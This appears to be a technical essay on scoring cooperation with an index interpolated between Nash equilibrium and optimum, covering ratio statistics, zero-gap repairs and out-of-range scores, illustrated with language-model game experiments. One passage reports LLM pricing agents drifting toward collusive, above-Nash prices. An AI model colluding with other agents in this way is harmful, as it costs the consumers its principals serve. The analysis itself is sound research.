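The payoffs of a lone defection are 1.5 and 0 in every row. Its score changes a hundredfold between e = 0.1 and e = 0.001 only because the reward for mutual cooperation has changed, even though mutual cooperation did not occur. In the bottom row, one lone defection in a hundred rounds of otherwise mutual cooperation is enough to put the pair's score well below the equilibrium's.

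These scores are arithmetically correct. A lone defection lowers the pair's total by 0.5 relative to equilibrium, and at e = 0.01 a round of mutual cooperation raises it by only 0.02, so it takes 25 such rounds to make up for one defection. The −25 correctly expresses the loss as a multiple of the possible gain, but it is a poor measure of how badly the players behaved or how many points they lost.

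### How errors grow

The derivatives of the index show how much an error in each input matters:

| Input | Change in the index per unit of error |
|---|---|
| Achieved welfare, W | 1 / g |
| Nash anchor, N | −(1 − I) / g |
| Cooperative anchor, O | −I / g |

All three have the gap in the denominator. They add up to zero because adding the same constant to W, N and O leaves the index unchanged.

The effect of an error in the anchors, O and N, depends on the score. For players close to the optimum, an error in O changes the score nearly as much as an error in W, while an error in N has almost no effect. Near equilibrium, the roles of O and N are reversed. Far below equilibrium, an error in either anchor has a large effect. At e = 0.01, the lone defection has I = −25 and g = 0.02, so the derivative of I with respect to N is −26 / 0.02, or −1,300. Raising N from 2 to 2.0001 therefore moves the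 score from −25 to about −25.13.

If the anchors come from a payoff table, only W has sampling error. Let σ be the standard deviation of welfare from one run to the next. The average over n independent runs gives an index with standard error

σ / (g√n),

so reaching a chosen standard error s takes n = (σ / gs)² runs. The gap enters as a square, and halving it quadruples the number of runs.

If half of a pair's rounds end in mutual defection, for a total payoff of 2, and half in a lone defection, for a total of 1.5, the standard deviation σ of the total is 0.25 whatever the gap e. Estimating the index with a standard error of 0.05 then takes 625 rounds at a gap of 0.2, 2,500 at 0.1 and 62,500 at 0.02. The average payoff is equally easy to estimate in all three games.

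### When the gap is itself an estimate

In large simulated worlds and in laboratory markets, researchers often have to measure the anchors as well. The denominator is then random, and dividing by it has some odd consequences.

If the estimated gap has a normal distribution, the index has no mean. Close to zero, the estimate is about half as likely to land between 0.005 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.02, but dividing by the smaller numbers makes the scores about twice as large. Each further halving of the range therefore adds roughly the same amount to the average size of the score, and since there are infinitely many halvings, the sum grows without bound. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to the statistics of ratios, points out that the variance does not exist either.

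This matters less when the gap is many standard errors from zero, because the estimated gap is then extremely unlikely to fall near zero. *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (2018) quotes an earlier finding that the distribution of such a ratio can have two peaks, be skewed, or look nearly normal, depending largely on how variable the denominator is relative to its mean. Hake's ratio, a measure of teaching that divides the average gain in test scores by the largest gain possible, has the same form as the interpolation index. According to *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (2024), a normal distribution usually fits real data on Hake's ratio closely when the data have a single peak.

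The problem is worst when there is no true gap between equilibrium and optimum. Suppose players are at an efficient equilibrium, so W, N and O have the same true value, and an analyst estimates each with an independent normal error of the same size. The estimated index is then noise divided by noise. Because the error in N appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the scores centre on 0.5, and half of them fall outside the range from −0.37 to 1.37. They follow a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has much heavier tails. As Franz notes, averaging any number of independent Cauchy draws gives a result exactly as spread out as a single draw. An analyst who averaged the scores from a thousand runs of this game could report that players captured about half of the available gain, even though there was no gain to capture.

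The statistician Edgar Fieller found a way to compute a confidence set that remains valid however small the gap is. For a candidate value r of the index, consider the difference

(W − N) − r(O − N).

If r is the true index, this difference averages zero. The 95 per cent confidence set contains every r for which the measured difference is small enough, relative to its standard error, to be consistent with zero. Squaring both sides of this condition gives a quadratic inequality in r. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) shows how to find the set by plotting the estimated gap and gain as a point, drawing an ellipse of uncertainty around it, and adding the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. The slopes between those two lines are the plausible values of the index. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the gap is zero, the slopes have no bound.

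The table gives the sets for four made-up results, with independent standard errors of 0.02 on W, N and O.

| Estimated gain, W − N | Estimated gap | Index | 95 per cent confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.5 | −1.59 to 2.59 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.5 | every number |
| −0.50 | 0.05 | −10 | below −4.4 or above 97 |

The confidence set is an ordinary interval exactly when the gap between equilibrium and optimum differs significantly from zero. In the bottom row it does not, and the set consists of all values below −4.4 and all values above 97. No outcome has a higher total than the optimum, so the true index cannot exceed 1, which rules out the values above 97. The players certainly did worse than equilibrium, with a loss of half a point, but the data put no lower limit on the index.

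A method that always gives a finite interval can have a real confidence level arbitrarily far below the advertised one, according to a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that Franz cites. The delta method, which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation, is one such method, and it gives −0.46 to 1.46 for the third row. When Franz recalculated one published study, Fieller's method put the upper limit of a ratio at 498, while every other method he tried put it below 10. Franz considers the delta method safe when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its mean, which for the index means that the estimated gap is more than three standard errors from zero.

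Dividing the average gain by the average gap also helps, because it avoids most of the problems that come from averaging per-run scores. Some researchers estimate both anchors separately in each run, compute a score per run and average the scores. A few runs will have a gap near zero by chance, and their huge scores dominate the average. In Franz's simulations this method was biased, and increasing the sample from 20 to 500 could make its confidence intervals less accurate, because they narrowed around the wrong value. Trimming the most extreme quarter of the ratios made the estimate steadier but did not remove the bias.

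### Five language models and a shared target

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models behave when the gap between equilibrium and optimum shrinks to zero and stays there. It uses a collective-risk game that other researchers devised to study cooperation on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining money with probability p.

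If nobody pays, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). If the group reaches the target exactly, the players keep 20 each on average. The two are equal at p = 0.5. Huynh and colleagues prove that nobody paying is an equilibrium at every risk below certainty, and that equilibria which reach the target exist only when p is at least 0.5. With the worst equilibrium as the Nash anchor, the gap per player is therefore

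20 − 40(1 − p) = 20(2p − 1) when p is above 0.5, and zero otherwise.

The study tested five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In the games relevant here, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1, with ten games per model at each level. These make up 550 of the study's 3,950 games. Four of the models paid about 20 units per player at every positive risk, whether or not the target was worth reaching, while Grok 4.20 paid between 29 and 40.

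Huynh and colleagues report contributions, success rates and the share of the best possible payoff that each model lost. Those figures are enough to calculate the interpolation index.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap per player | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
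| Qwen3-235B | −1.8 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | −2.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Qwen3-235B's row is the most instructive. Its players typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so every group missed the target at these four risk levels. They played this way at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, and their expected payoff fell from 8.8 units to 2.2. Yet the score rose from −1.8 to −0.1. The equilibrium payoff also fell, from 16 to 4, which cut the loss relative to equilibrium to a quarter of its size. The gap between equilibrium and optimum became four times as large, so the negative score shrank by a factor of about 16. A reader who saw only the index would wrongly conclude that Qwen3-235B does better as the risk rises.

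Claude Haiku 4.5 always reached the target at these risks but tended to contribute slightly more than necessary. An excess of 1.2 units per player lowers the index by 0.075 at p = 0.9 and by 0.3 at p = 0.6. At p = 0.51, where the gap between equilibrium and optimum is only 0.4, the same excess would produce a score of −2.

Luck would have had a similar effect if the scores had used actual payoffs. Huynh and colleagues used the same ten random draws for every set of ten games. All ten draws were below 0.47, so every group that missed the target at p = 0.5 or above suffered the catastrophe. They report expected payoffs to remove the effect of luck. With actual payoffs, Qwen3-235B would have scored −4 at p = 0.6 but only −0.25 at p = 0.9.

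Huynh and colleagues also counted how many games gave the players a lower expected payoff than the worst equilibrium.

| Model | Below the worst equilibrium, p from 0.6 to 0.9 (40 games) | Below the worst equilibrium, p from 0 to 0.4 (50 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 93% | 100% |

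At the low risks, the only equilibrium is that nobody pays. This is also the best outcome for the group, so the gap between equilibrium and optimum is zero. In 240 of the 250 games, the models lost money relative to equilibrium, and the index divides that loss by zero. The other ten are GPT-5.6 Luna's games at zero risk, where it paid nothing and the index is 0/0.

The losses at low risk were large. At p = 0.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept 20 units per player, while contributing nothing would have left each player with 36 on average. At p = 0, it gave up half its money even though there was no risk of catastrophe.

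Caution or the wording of the instructions may explain part of this. A risk-averse enough player could prefer a certain 20 units to a 90 per cent chance of 40. Risk aversion also changes where the gap closes. For a player who values money by its square root, the two plans tie at p = 0.29 instead of 0.5. Risk aversion cannot explain paying when p is 0, but the standard instructions said that the group "must" reach the target and never told the players what they were trying to achieve. When the researchers used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, average payments at zero risk fell from 20 units to 1.4 for Gemini and from 20.9 to 0.3 for Claude, but both still paid about 20 at p = 0.1.

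### What the usual repairs do

Most analysts leave a game out when its gap is zero. This acknowledges that the formula does not work there, and if the anchors come from a payoff table, it does not distort the scores of the remaining games, but it does change what the results cover. In the collective-risk experiment, about two thirds of the five models' combined payoff losses came at risks of 0.5 or below, the levels at which the gap is zero. Dropping those games would give Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite a perfect record, although it lost 21 per cent of the payoff available across all eleven risk levels. Exclusion hides the harm done in games where selfish players would have done none, so it most favours an agent that cooperates out of habit, whether or not cooperating helps.

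Measured anchors can also come out in the wrong order. AI safety researchers use an index of the same form, called performance gap recovered, when they train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The index is 0 at the weak model's accuracy and 1 at the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model is more accurate than the strong model trained on correct answers, the denominator is negative and an improvement lowers the index. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the metric invalid in that case. The same could happen in the Melting Pot scenarios where the exploiter did no better than random play.

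Excluding games based on a noisy estimate of the gap also favors overestimates. Suppose the true gap is 0.05, its estimate has a standard error of 0.028, and an analyst keeps a game only if the estimated gap differs significantly from zero. Only estimates above 0.055 pass, so they are all too large and the scores tend to be too close to zero. Franz warns that if researchers report only the ratios with bounded confidence intervals, the true coverage of those intervals can be arbitrarily low.

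Other repairs keep the same games but change the index's denominator. The table applies several of them to the prisoner's dilemma with the shrinking reward. When e is 0, the players' payoffs total 2 if both cooperate or both defect, and still total 1.5 if only one defects.

| Repair | Optimum, gap 0.2 | Lone defection, gap 0.2 | Optimum, gap 0.02 | Lone defection, gap 0.02 | Lone defection, gap 0 |
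|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −2.5 | 1 | −25 | undefined |
| Drop gaps below 0.1 | 1 | −2.5 | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Replace gaps below 0.1 with 0.1 | 1 | −2.5 | 0.2 | −5 | −5 |
| Add 0.1 to every gap | 0.67 | −1.67 | 0.17 | −4.17 | −5 |
| Add 0.00000001 to every gap | 1 | −2.5 | 1 | −25 | −50,000,000 |
| If the gap is 0, give 1 for the optimum and 0 for any loss | 1 | −2.5 | 1 | −25 | 0 |

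Requiring a minimum gap between the equilibrium and optimum payoffs limits how negative scores can get, since no lone defection in this dilemma can then score below −5. But someone has to choose the minimum, and games just below it are dropped while games just above it are kept. In the collective-risk experiment, a minimum of 5 units per player would drop the games at p = 0.6, which include the worst scores of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20. The minimum is also in payoff units, so the same number means something different in a game scored in cents than in one scored in dollars.

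Replacing small gaps with a minimum value keeps every game and makes the score continuous, but the optimum then scores less than 1 in those games. If the minimum is 0.1, two players who cooperate perfectly at a gap of 0.02 score 0.2, the same as players who capture a fifth of a large gap. This is reasonable for some purposes, because it gives little credit where there was little to gain. Adding a constant to every denominator has the same effect on small gaps, but it also pulls the scores for large gaps towards zero.

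Adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which programmers often do only to stop their code from crashing, is probably the most dangerous repair in the table. It leaves ordinary scores almost unchanged, but it turns an undefined score into minus fifty million, which then enters the next calculation as data. When play matches both the equilibrium and the optimum, the same code gives exactly 0, so GPT-5.6 Luna's flawless games at zero risk would get the same score as a group that gained nothing over equilibrium.

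The remaining option is to assign a score by convention. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues do this for the price of anarchy, which they set to 1 if the lowest possible travel cost is zero. The right convention for the index depends on the score's purpose. If the score is meant to show whether a group reached the best available outcome, efficient play in a zero-gap game should score 1. But a zero-gap game provides no evidence of whether the players did better than they would have through self-interest alone, so for that purpose a score of 0 or 1 would be misleading.

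A convention for losses is harder to defend. Under scikit-learn's rule, any loss in a zero-gap game would score 0, so at p = 0 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gave up half its money, would get the same score as Grok 4.20, which gave up 94 per cent. The rule also makes the score jump when the gap disappears. A lone defection scores −25 when the gap is 0.02 and −250 when it is 0.002, but 0 when there is no gap.

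## Scores below zero and above one

A wide gap between the two anchors, Nash equilibrium and cooperation, keeps the index from exploding, but scores can still fall below 0 or above 1. How far they can fall outside that range depends on the game's best and worst outcomes.

### The range a game allows

The index rises in a straight line with welfare, so its extremes come at the extremes of welfare:

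(worst W − N) / (O − N) ≤ I ≤ (best W − N) / (O − N).

The upper limit is 1 only if O is the highest attainable value of the quantity being scored. The lower limit varies from game to game. Suppose the equilibrium total is 10 and the worst possible total is 6. The lower limit is −4 if the optimum is 11, and −0.4 if the optimum is 20. A score of −0.4 is therefore the worst possible result in the second game, 4 points below the equilibrium total, but only 0.4 points below it in the first.

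In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the lowest possible score is 0, because mutual defection has the lowest total in the table. Scores could fall below zero in the dilemma with the shrinking reward, because a lone defection there produced a lower total than mutual defection.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* reports scores below 0 and above 1. Two language-model agents set prices under one of two prompts. When the prompt included a warning against undermining profitability, one of seven runs ended above the monopoly price, so its price index exceeded 1. Such a score indicates a mistake, because the firms would have earned more by charging less. When the prompt instead included a statement that lower prices sell more, the average price was 1.398, about 0.075 below the Nash price, and the index was −0.166.

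When the study added a third seller that chose its prices at random, the Nash price fell to about 1.38 and the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices shrank from 0.45 to less than 0.2. Under the second prompt, the agents' prices averaged 1.290, for a score of −0.571. This average was only slightly further below the Nash price than before, but the score was more than three times as negative. According to the paper, prices this low may reflect excessive competitive pressure, so a regulator should not read a more negative score as a better result.

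### Who lost, and why

A negative group score means the players together earned less than they would have in equilibrium. A negative score for one player may only mean that another player gained at their expense, as in the lone defection where the defector scored 2 and the victim scored −1.

The group score and the individual scores are linked. Write g₁, g₂ and so on for the players' own gaps, each the difference between a player's payoff at the optimum and at equilibrium. Then

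I = (g₁I₁ + g₂I₂ + …) / (g₁ + g₂ + …).

The group's score is the average of the individual scores, weighted by each player's gap, which is the amount that player stands to gain from cooperation. When the gaps are equal, this is the plain average of profit gains that Eschenbaum and colleagues use. If all the gaps are positive and O is the true maximum, the weighted average cannot exceed 1, so one player can score above 1 only if another scores below 1.

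When the group's own score is negative, the players have destroyed value. They may have misunderstood the game, or tried to coordinate and failed. Sellers may also care about beating each other, not just about profit. Fiala and Suetens, whose oligopoly data include a treatment that scored −2.40, suggest that rivalry in groups of more than two explains their negative average.

Punishment also produces negative scores, and it can be part of successful cooperation. In the laboratory market with 60 computerised buyers, two sellers who both charge 0 earn nothing, and that round scores −1 if the Nash anchor is a shared price of 2. Nine rounds at the monopoly price and one such price war average 0.8, but fear of the price war may keep prices high in the other nine. A seller who set the wrong price by accident would produce the same average, so the two cases can be told apart only from the round-by-round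 record.

### Taking turns to defect

The most avoidable cause of a score above 1 is a cooperative anchor set below the highest average payoff the players can reach. Suppose a lone defector gets 5, mutual cooperators get 2 each, mutual defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player still does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But two players who take turns defecting average 2.5 each, more than the 2 they would get by always cooperating.

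| Pattern of play | Average payoffs | Total | Score with O = 4 (mutual cooperation) | Score with O = 5 (highest total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always cooperate | (2, 2) | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| They take turns to defect | (2.5, 2.5) | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| One always exploits the other | (5, 0) | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Many definitions of the prisoner's dilemma rule this out with an extra condition. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) follows the political scientist Robert Axelrod in requiring that mutual cooperation pay more than the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. Axelrod's values of 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet this condition, since 3 is more than 2.5. Cutting the reward for cooperation from 3 to 2 would violate it.

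Agents can learn to take turns without instruction. *How individuals learn to take turns* simulated learners who repeated actions that had brought them high payoffs. In one version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 0 and mutual defection gave each −200, while a lone defector got 500 and the other player −300. Taking turns defecting therefore gave each player an average of 100, and the learners settled on it. On an index that sets mutual defection at 0 and mutual cooperation at 1, they would score (100 + 200) / (0 + 200) = 1.5. With the lone defector's payoff cut to 100, alternating averaged −100, and the learners cooperated simultaneously instead.

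Moving the upper anchor to the highest total payoff, as in the last column of the table, brings the maximum score back to 1. It also lowers the score for steady mutual cooperation to 0.67 and gives a perfect score to a pair in which one player takes everything. Total welfare is the same whether the players take turns fairly or one exploits the other, so no anchor on that scale can give the two cases different scores.

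### Six language models under five mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues provide a good test of how to read such scores, because they used games in which the group cannot leave the interval but individual players can. Alongside the prisoner's dilemma, they used three other games:

- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that number. Otherwise the player with the lower number receives it plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2.
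- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, three players each choose whether to contribute 1 point. The contributions grow by half, and all three players split them equally.

In all four games, the total payoff is lowest when everyone defects and highest when everyone cooperates, though in some games other outcomes tie with these. The group's score therefore always lies between 0 and 1. The ranges for a single player follow from the payoff tables.

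| Game | Lowest score for one player | Highest score for one player |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | 2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Trust game | −0.67 | 2.67 |
| Public goods game | −1 | 2 |

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning (Gemini-R) and one without (Gemini-B). Their instructions were to maximise their own points. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, in the plain games and under mechanisms meant to make cooperation pay:

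- Repetition keeps the same players together, with an 80 per cent chance of another round and a record of the last three.
- Reputation changes partners every round and shows each player the new partner's history. A fuller version (Reputation+) adds the history of that partner's earlier partners, which the basic version (Reputation−) leaves out.
- Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose rule everyone knows in advance.
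- Contracts let players agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals and chose one by vote. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so any differences come from how the models used them.

They then rescaled the payoffs in each game so that 0 is a player's payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They averaged the rescaled payoffs over the four games. "Mean" is a model's score against an even mix of all six. "Fitness" is its score after 1,000 steps of simulated evolution, in which models that earn more make up a growing share of the population.

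| Mechanism | Measure | Population | Claude | Gemini-R | Gemini-B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean | 0.072 | 0.111 | 0.085 | 0.133 | 0.143 | −0.132 | 0.090 |
| None | Fitness | 0.021 | −0.026 | −0.020 | −0.060 | 0.021 | −0.335 | −0.061 |
| Repetition | Mean | 0.587 | 0.624 | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.588 | 0.496 | 0.535 |
| Repetition | Fitness | 0.992 | 0.810 | 0.972 | 0.912 | 0.788 | 0.643 | 0.616 |
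| Reputation− | Mean | 0.321 | 0.375 | 0.284 | 0.200 | 0.325 | 0.344 | 0.399 |
| Reputation+ | Mean | 0.227 | 0.273 | 0.146 | 0.089 | 0.281 | 0.259 | 0.315 |
| Mediation | Mean | 0.695 | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.853 | 0.760 | 0.243 | 0.583 |
| Mediation | Fitness | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.251 | 0.606 |
| Contracts | Mean | 0.801 | 0.557 | 1.055 | 1.138 | 0.831 | 0.450 | 0.778 |
| Contracts | Fitness | 0.999 | 0.798 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.901 | 0.372 | 0.714 |

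The population column measures cooperation, while the columns for individual models measure earnings. The population score rises from 0.072 without a mechanism to 0.801 with contracts, and evolution pushes the scores for repetition, mediation and contracts close to 1. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the most cooperative model but got the lowest score. It played the cooperative action about half the time in three of the games, while the other models nearly always defected.

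GPT-4o's fitness of −0.335 is the average of its scores in four games: about −0.53 in the prisoner's dilemma, −0.49 in the traveler's dilemma, −0.22 in the public goods game and −0.09 in the trust game. The prisoner's dilemma score is close to the −0.5 that a player would get by cooperating half the time against constant defectors, which earns an average of half a point per round. The score alone does not show why GPT-4o cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues read its written reasoning and found cases in which it recognised that one action was always better but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable", so at least some of its negative score came from confusion rather than generosity.

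A player can score above 1 by exploiting others, as Claude did under mediation. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude averaged 2.083 points, a score of 1.08. Mediation involves no payments, so Claude could average more than 2 only by sometimes defecting against a cooperator, which earns 3 points and is the only payoff above 2 in that game.

A contract can also raise a player's score above 1 without anyone defecting. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects gives the other player 2 points, and that player B gives player A half a point whatever happens. Cooperating is now the better choice for both players. They end up with 2.5 and 1.5 points, which score 1.5 and 0.5. The total is still 4, so the group's score is 1, and B is still better off than under mutual defection. A's extra half point comes from B's share of the gains.

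Under contracts, Gemini-B scored 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1.28 in the public goods game, 1.11 in the traveler's dilemma and 1.16 in the trust game, for an average of 1.138. The averages alone do not show how much of the excess above 1 came from contract payments and how much from ordinary exploitation. In the public goods game, the group's score equals the share of players who contribute, so a score of 0.876 means that about one choice in eight was a defection. A defection can raise a player's score at most 1 above the cooperative level, so defections could account for a combined excess of at most 0.74 across the six models. Qwen-30B (1.55), Gemini-B (1.28) and Gemini-R (1.21) exceeded 1 by a combined 1.05, so some of the excess must have come from payments.

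Claude lost out in that game, scoring −0.31. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. They report a margin of plus or minus 0.62 points, or 1.25 on the index, so a few unfavorable agreements may explain the result. The high scores were also temporary. Gemini-B dropped from 1.138 to 0.999 after the simulated evolution, in which less successful models became less common, leaving fewer partners to profit from.

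Payments can even reverse the sign of an individual score. In another example from Tewolde and colleagues, player 1 can take 1 point and leave player 2 with nothing, or take nothing and let player 2 earn 10. Player 1 takes the point in equilibrium. If player 2 promises to pay 5 for the other choice, both end up with 5. Player 1's anchors are 1 at equilibrium and 0 at the optimum without payments, so a rise in income from 1 to 5 gives a score of (5 − 1) / (0 − 1) = −4. An individual score can only be interpreted if the player earns more at the optimum without payments than in equilibrium, as every player does in the four dilemmas.

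### Thirteen models and a two-sided score

Sinishaw and colleagues limited their scores to the range from −1 to 1 by using a separate denominator for losses:

score = (W − N) / (O − N) if W is at least N,

score = (W − N) / (N − worst W) if W is below N.

N is still the worst symmetric equilibrium, and the outcome with the lowest joint payoff scores −1. The second denominator is also zero in constant-sum games, so it does not help there.

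The study covered about 53,000 runs. The two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, played only the two-player games, which had 2 to 10 actions. Eleven smaller open-weight models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, also played games between teams of two or three agents. In the two-player games, each copy gave a probability for every action, and the researchers computed the expected joint payoff from the two answers. They also rotated the action labels so that copies that always preferred the first option would not appear to be coordinating.

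Gemini averaged between 0.77 and 1.00 for each number of actions. Most open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, and two of them reached 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt and public goods games. Model size did not predict success. The lowest scores came from games in which the copies had to choose different actions. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B fell below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, and Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes.

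A simple anti-coordination game shows the cause. Each player chooses between two actions and gets 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both copies choose the first action with probability p, their score is −(2p − 1)², which is never above zero and reaches −0.5 when p is about 0.85. These negative scores indicate failed coordination rather than hostility, because the identical reasoning that helps two copies match makes it hard for them to differ.

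Team games were harder. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B led in nearly every type of game, and DeepSeek reached 0.59 in threshold games, where both teams are rewarded only if each reaches its own target. Other models scored as low as −0.49. With three actions, almost every model scored below zero in almost every type. Gemma 4 e4B went from 0.13 to −0.12 in team coordination games, but the two scores have different denominators, so the difference of 0.25 doesn't measure anything.

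The separate denominator does solve one problem, which is that the interpolation index can give very different scores to equally bad results. In a ten-action version of the bare anti-coordination game, two players who choose at random differ nine times in ten, so the equilibrium total is 1.8, compared with an optimum of 2. Copies that choose the same action get nothing and score −9 on the interpolation index. In the opposite game, where players are rewarded for matching, the random equilibrium yields 0.2, and copies that fail to match score −0.11. Both pairs got the worst result available, and the two-sided score gives both −1.

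The drawback of the two-sided score is that a point gained and a point lost no longer count equally. In the earlier game with N = 10, O = 11 and a worst total of 6, totals of 11 and 9 average to the equilibrium value of 10, but their two-sided scores are 1 and −0.25, which average 0.375. Totals of 11 and 7 average one point below equilibrium, but their scores still average 0.125.

The distortion is larger in the ten-action anti-coordination game. Suppose each copy picks one action at random in every trial and reports it as certain. This is equilibrium play, but on average nine trials in ten score 1 and the other scores −1, which gives a mean of 0.8. If each copy instead reports equal probabilities for all ten actions, every trial scores 0. Sinishaw and colleagues average scores over 12 to 30 trials per game, so variation between trials could have shifted their results in this way. Averaging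 the payoffs first and then scoring the average would remove the problem within a game. The interpolation index gives the same result in either order.

The two-sided score also depends on outcomes that players never come near. Adding an outcome with a total of −90 to the same game would change the score for a total of 9 from −0.25 to −0.01, even if everyone played as before.

### Clipping, bending or leaving the scale open

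A simpler way to keep scores between 0 and 1 is to clip them, replacing lower scores with 0 and higher scores with 1. The table compares the three options in the game with N = 10, O = 11 and a worst total of 6.

| Totals achieved | Open score | Two-sided score | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| 11 and 9 equally often | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
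| 11 and 7 equally often | −1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Clipping negative scores to zero removes the size of each loss, and averaging the clipped scores conceals that any loss occurred. Clipping also turns noise into apparent cooperation. If measurement error gives each run's score a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25, a group at exact equilibrium averages about 0.1 after clipping instead of 0, and a group at the optimum averages about 0.9 instead of 1.

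Clipping individual scores to between 0 and 1 can bias the population mean in either direction. In Tewolde and colleagues' results without a mechanism, replacing GPT-4o's −0.132 with 0 raises the mean from 0.072 to 0.094. In their public goods game with contracts, clipping all six models' scores lowers the mean from 0.88 to 0.75, because clipping removes what some models received but only part of what the others paid.

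Friedrich and colleagues considered clipping negative profit gains to zero so that they could take a geometric mean, which multiplies the firms' gains together before taking a root. They rejected the idea because one firm at or below its Nash profit would make the whole market look competitive, even if another firm earned far more than it would under competition. A plain average of clipped gains instead overstates collusion when a firm falls below its Nash profit. Gains of −0.1 and 0.3 become 0 and 0.3 and average 0.15, so a market in which one firm exploits the other looks more collusive than one in which both gain 0.1.

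*M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of language models' social behaviour, clips a measure in which the equilibrium scores 1. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, a player at equilibrium bluffs with the lowest card a third of the time. The score is 1 minus the model's relative distance from that rate, with negative values clipped to 0. A model therefore scores 0 if it never bluffs, bluffs two thirds of the time or always bluffs. Clipping is reasonable here if the aim is to stop one extreme habit from dominating an average across behaviours, but readers cannot tell from a score of 0 whether the model bluffs too little or too much.

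Clipping is also defensible when an out-of-range value can only be measurement error, such as an estimated score of 1.03 in a game whose true ceiling is 1, provided that the analyst averages the scores before clipping. Gemini-B's score of 1.138 does not meet this condition, because contracts make such earnings possible. The two-sided score is suited to reporting how much of the possible harm a group caused in a single game. It requires a worst outcome that players could plausibly reach.

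Open scores keep the most information and should be the default for analysis, but a reader cannot judge a negative score without knowing the game's range. An easy fix is to print the floor beside the score. A score of −0.4 is a small loss if the floor is −4, but it is the worst the players could have done if the floor is −0.4.

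## Changing the units and zero points of payoffs

Payoff numbers depend partly on the analyst's choices, such as whether to record profits in dollars or cents, whether to include a firm's fixed costs, and whether to score two players on different point scales. Some of these choices don't affect the interpolation index, but others can change the same outcome's score from 1 to 0.44 without changing any player's incentives.

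### What cancels

Suppose an analyst multiplies every player's payoffs by the same positive number a, then adds a constant to each player's payoffs, possibly a different one for each player. If the constants add up to B, every total W becomes aW + B. The outcome with the highest total is still the same outcome. The equilibria also stay the same, because a player who preferred one action to another still does. The index becomes

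[(aW + B) − (aN + B)] / [(aO + B) − (aN + B)] = a(W − N) / a(O − N) = I.

The subtractions remove the constants and the division removes the multiplier.

The price of anarchy contains no subtraction, so the added constants don't cancel and it becomes (aO + B) / (aN + B). In the standard prisoner's dilemma (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 and 0 for a lone defection), adding 10 to one player's payoffs lowers the price of anarchy from 4/2 = 2 to 14/12 = 1.17. A lone defection still scores (13 − 12) / (14 − 12) = 0.5 on the index. Subtracting 1 from each player's payoffs instead makes the equilibrium total zero and the price of anarchy undefined.

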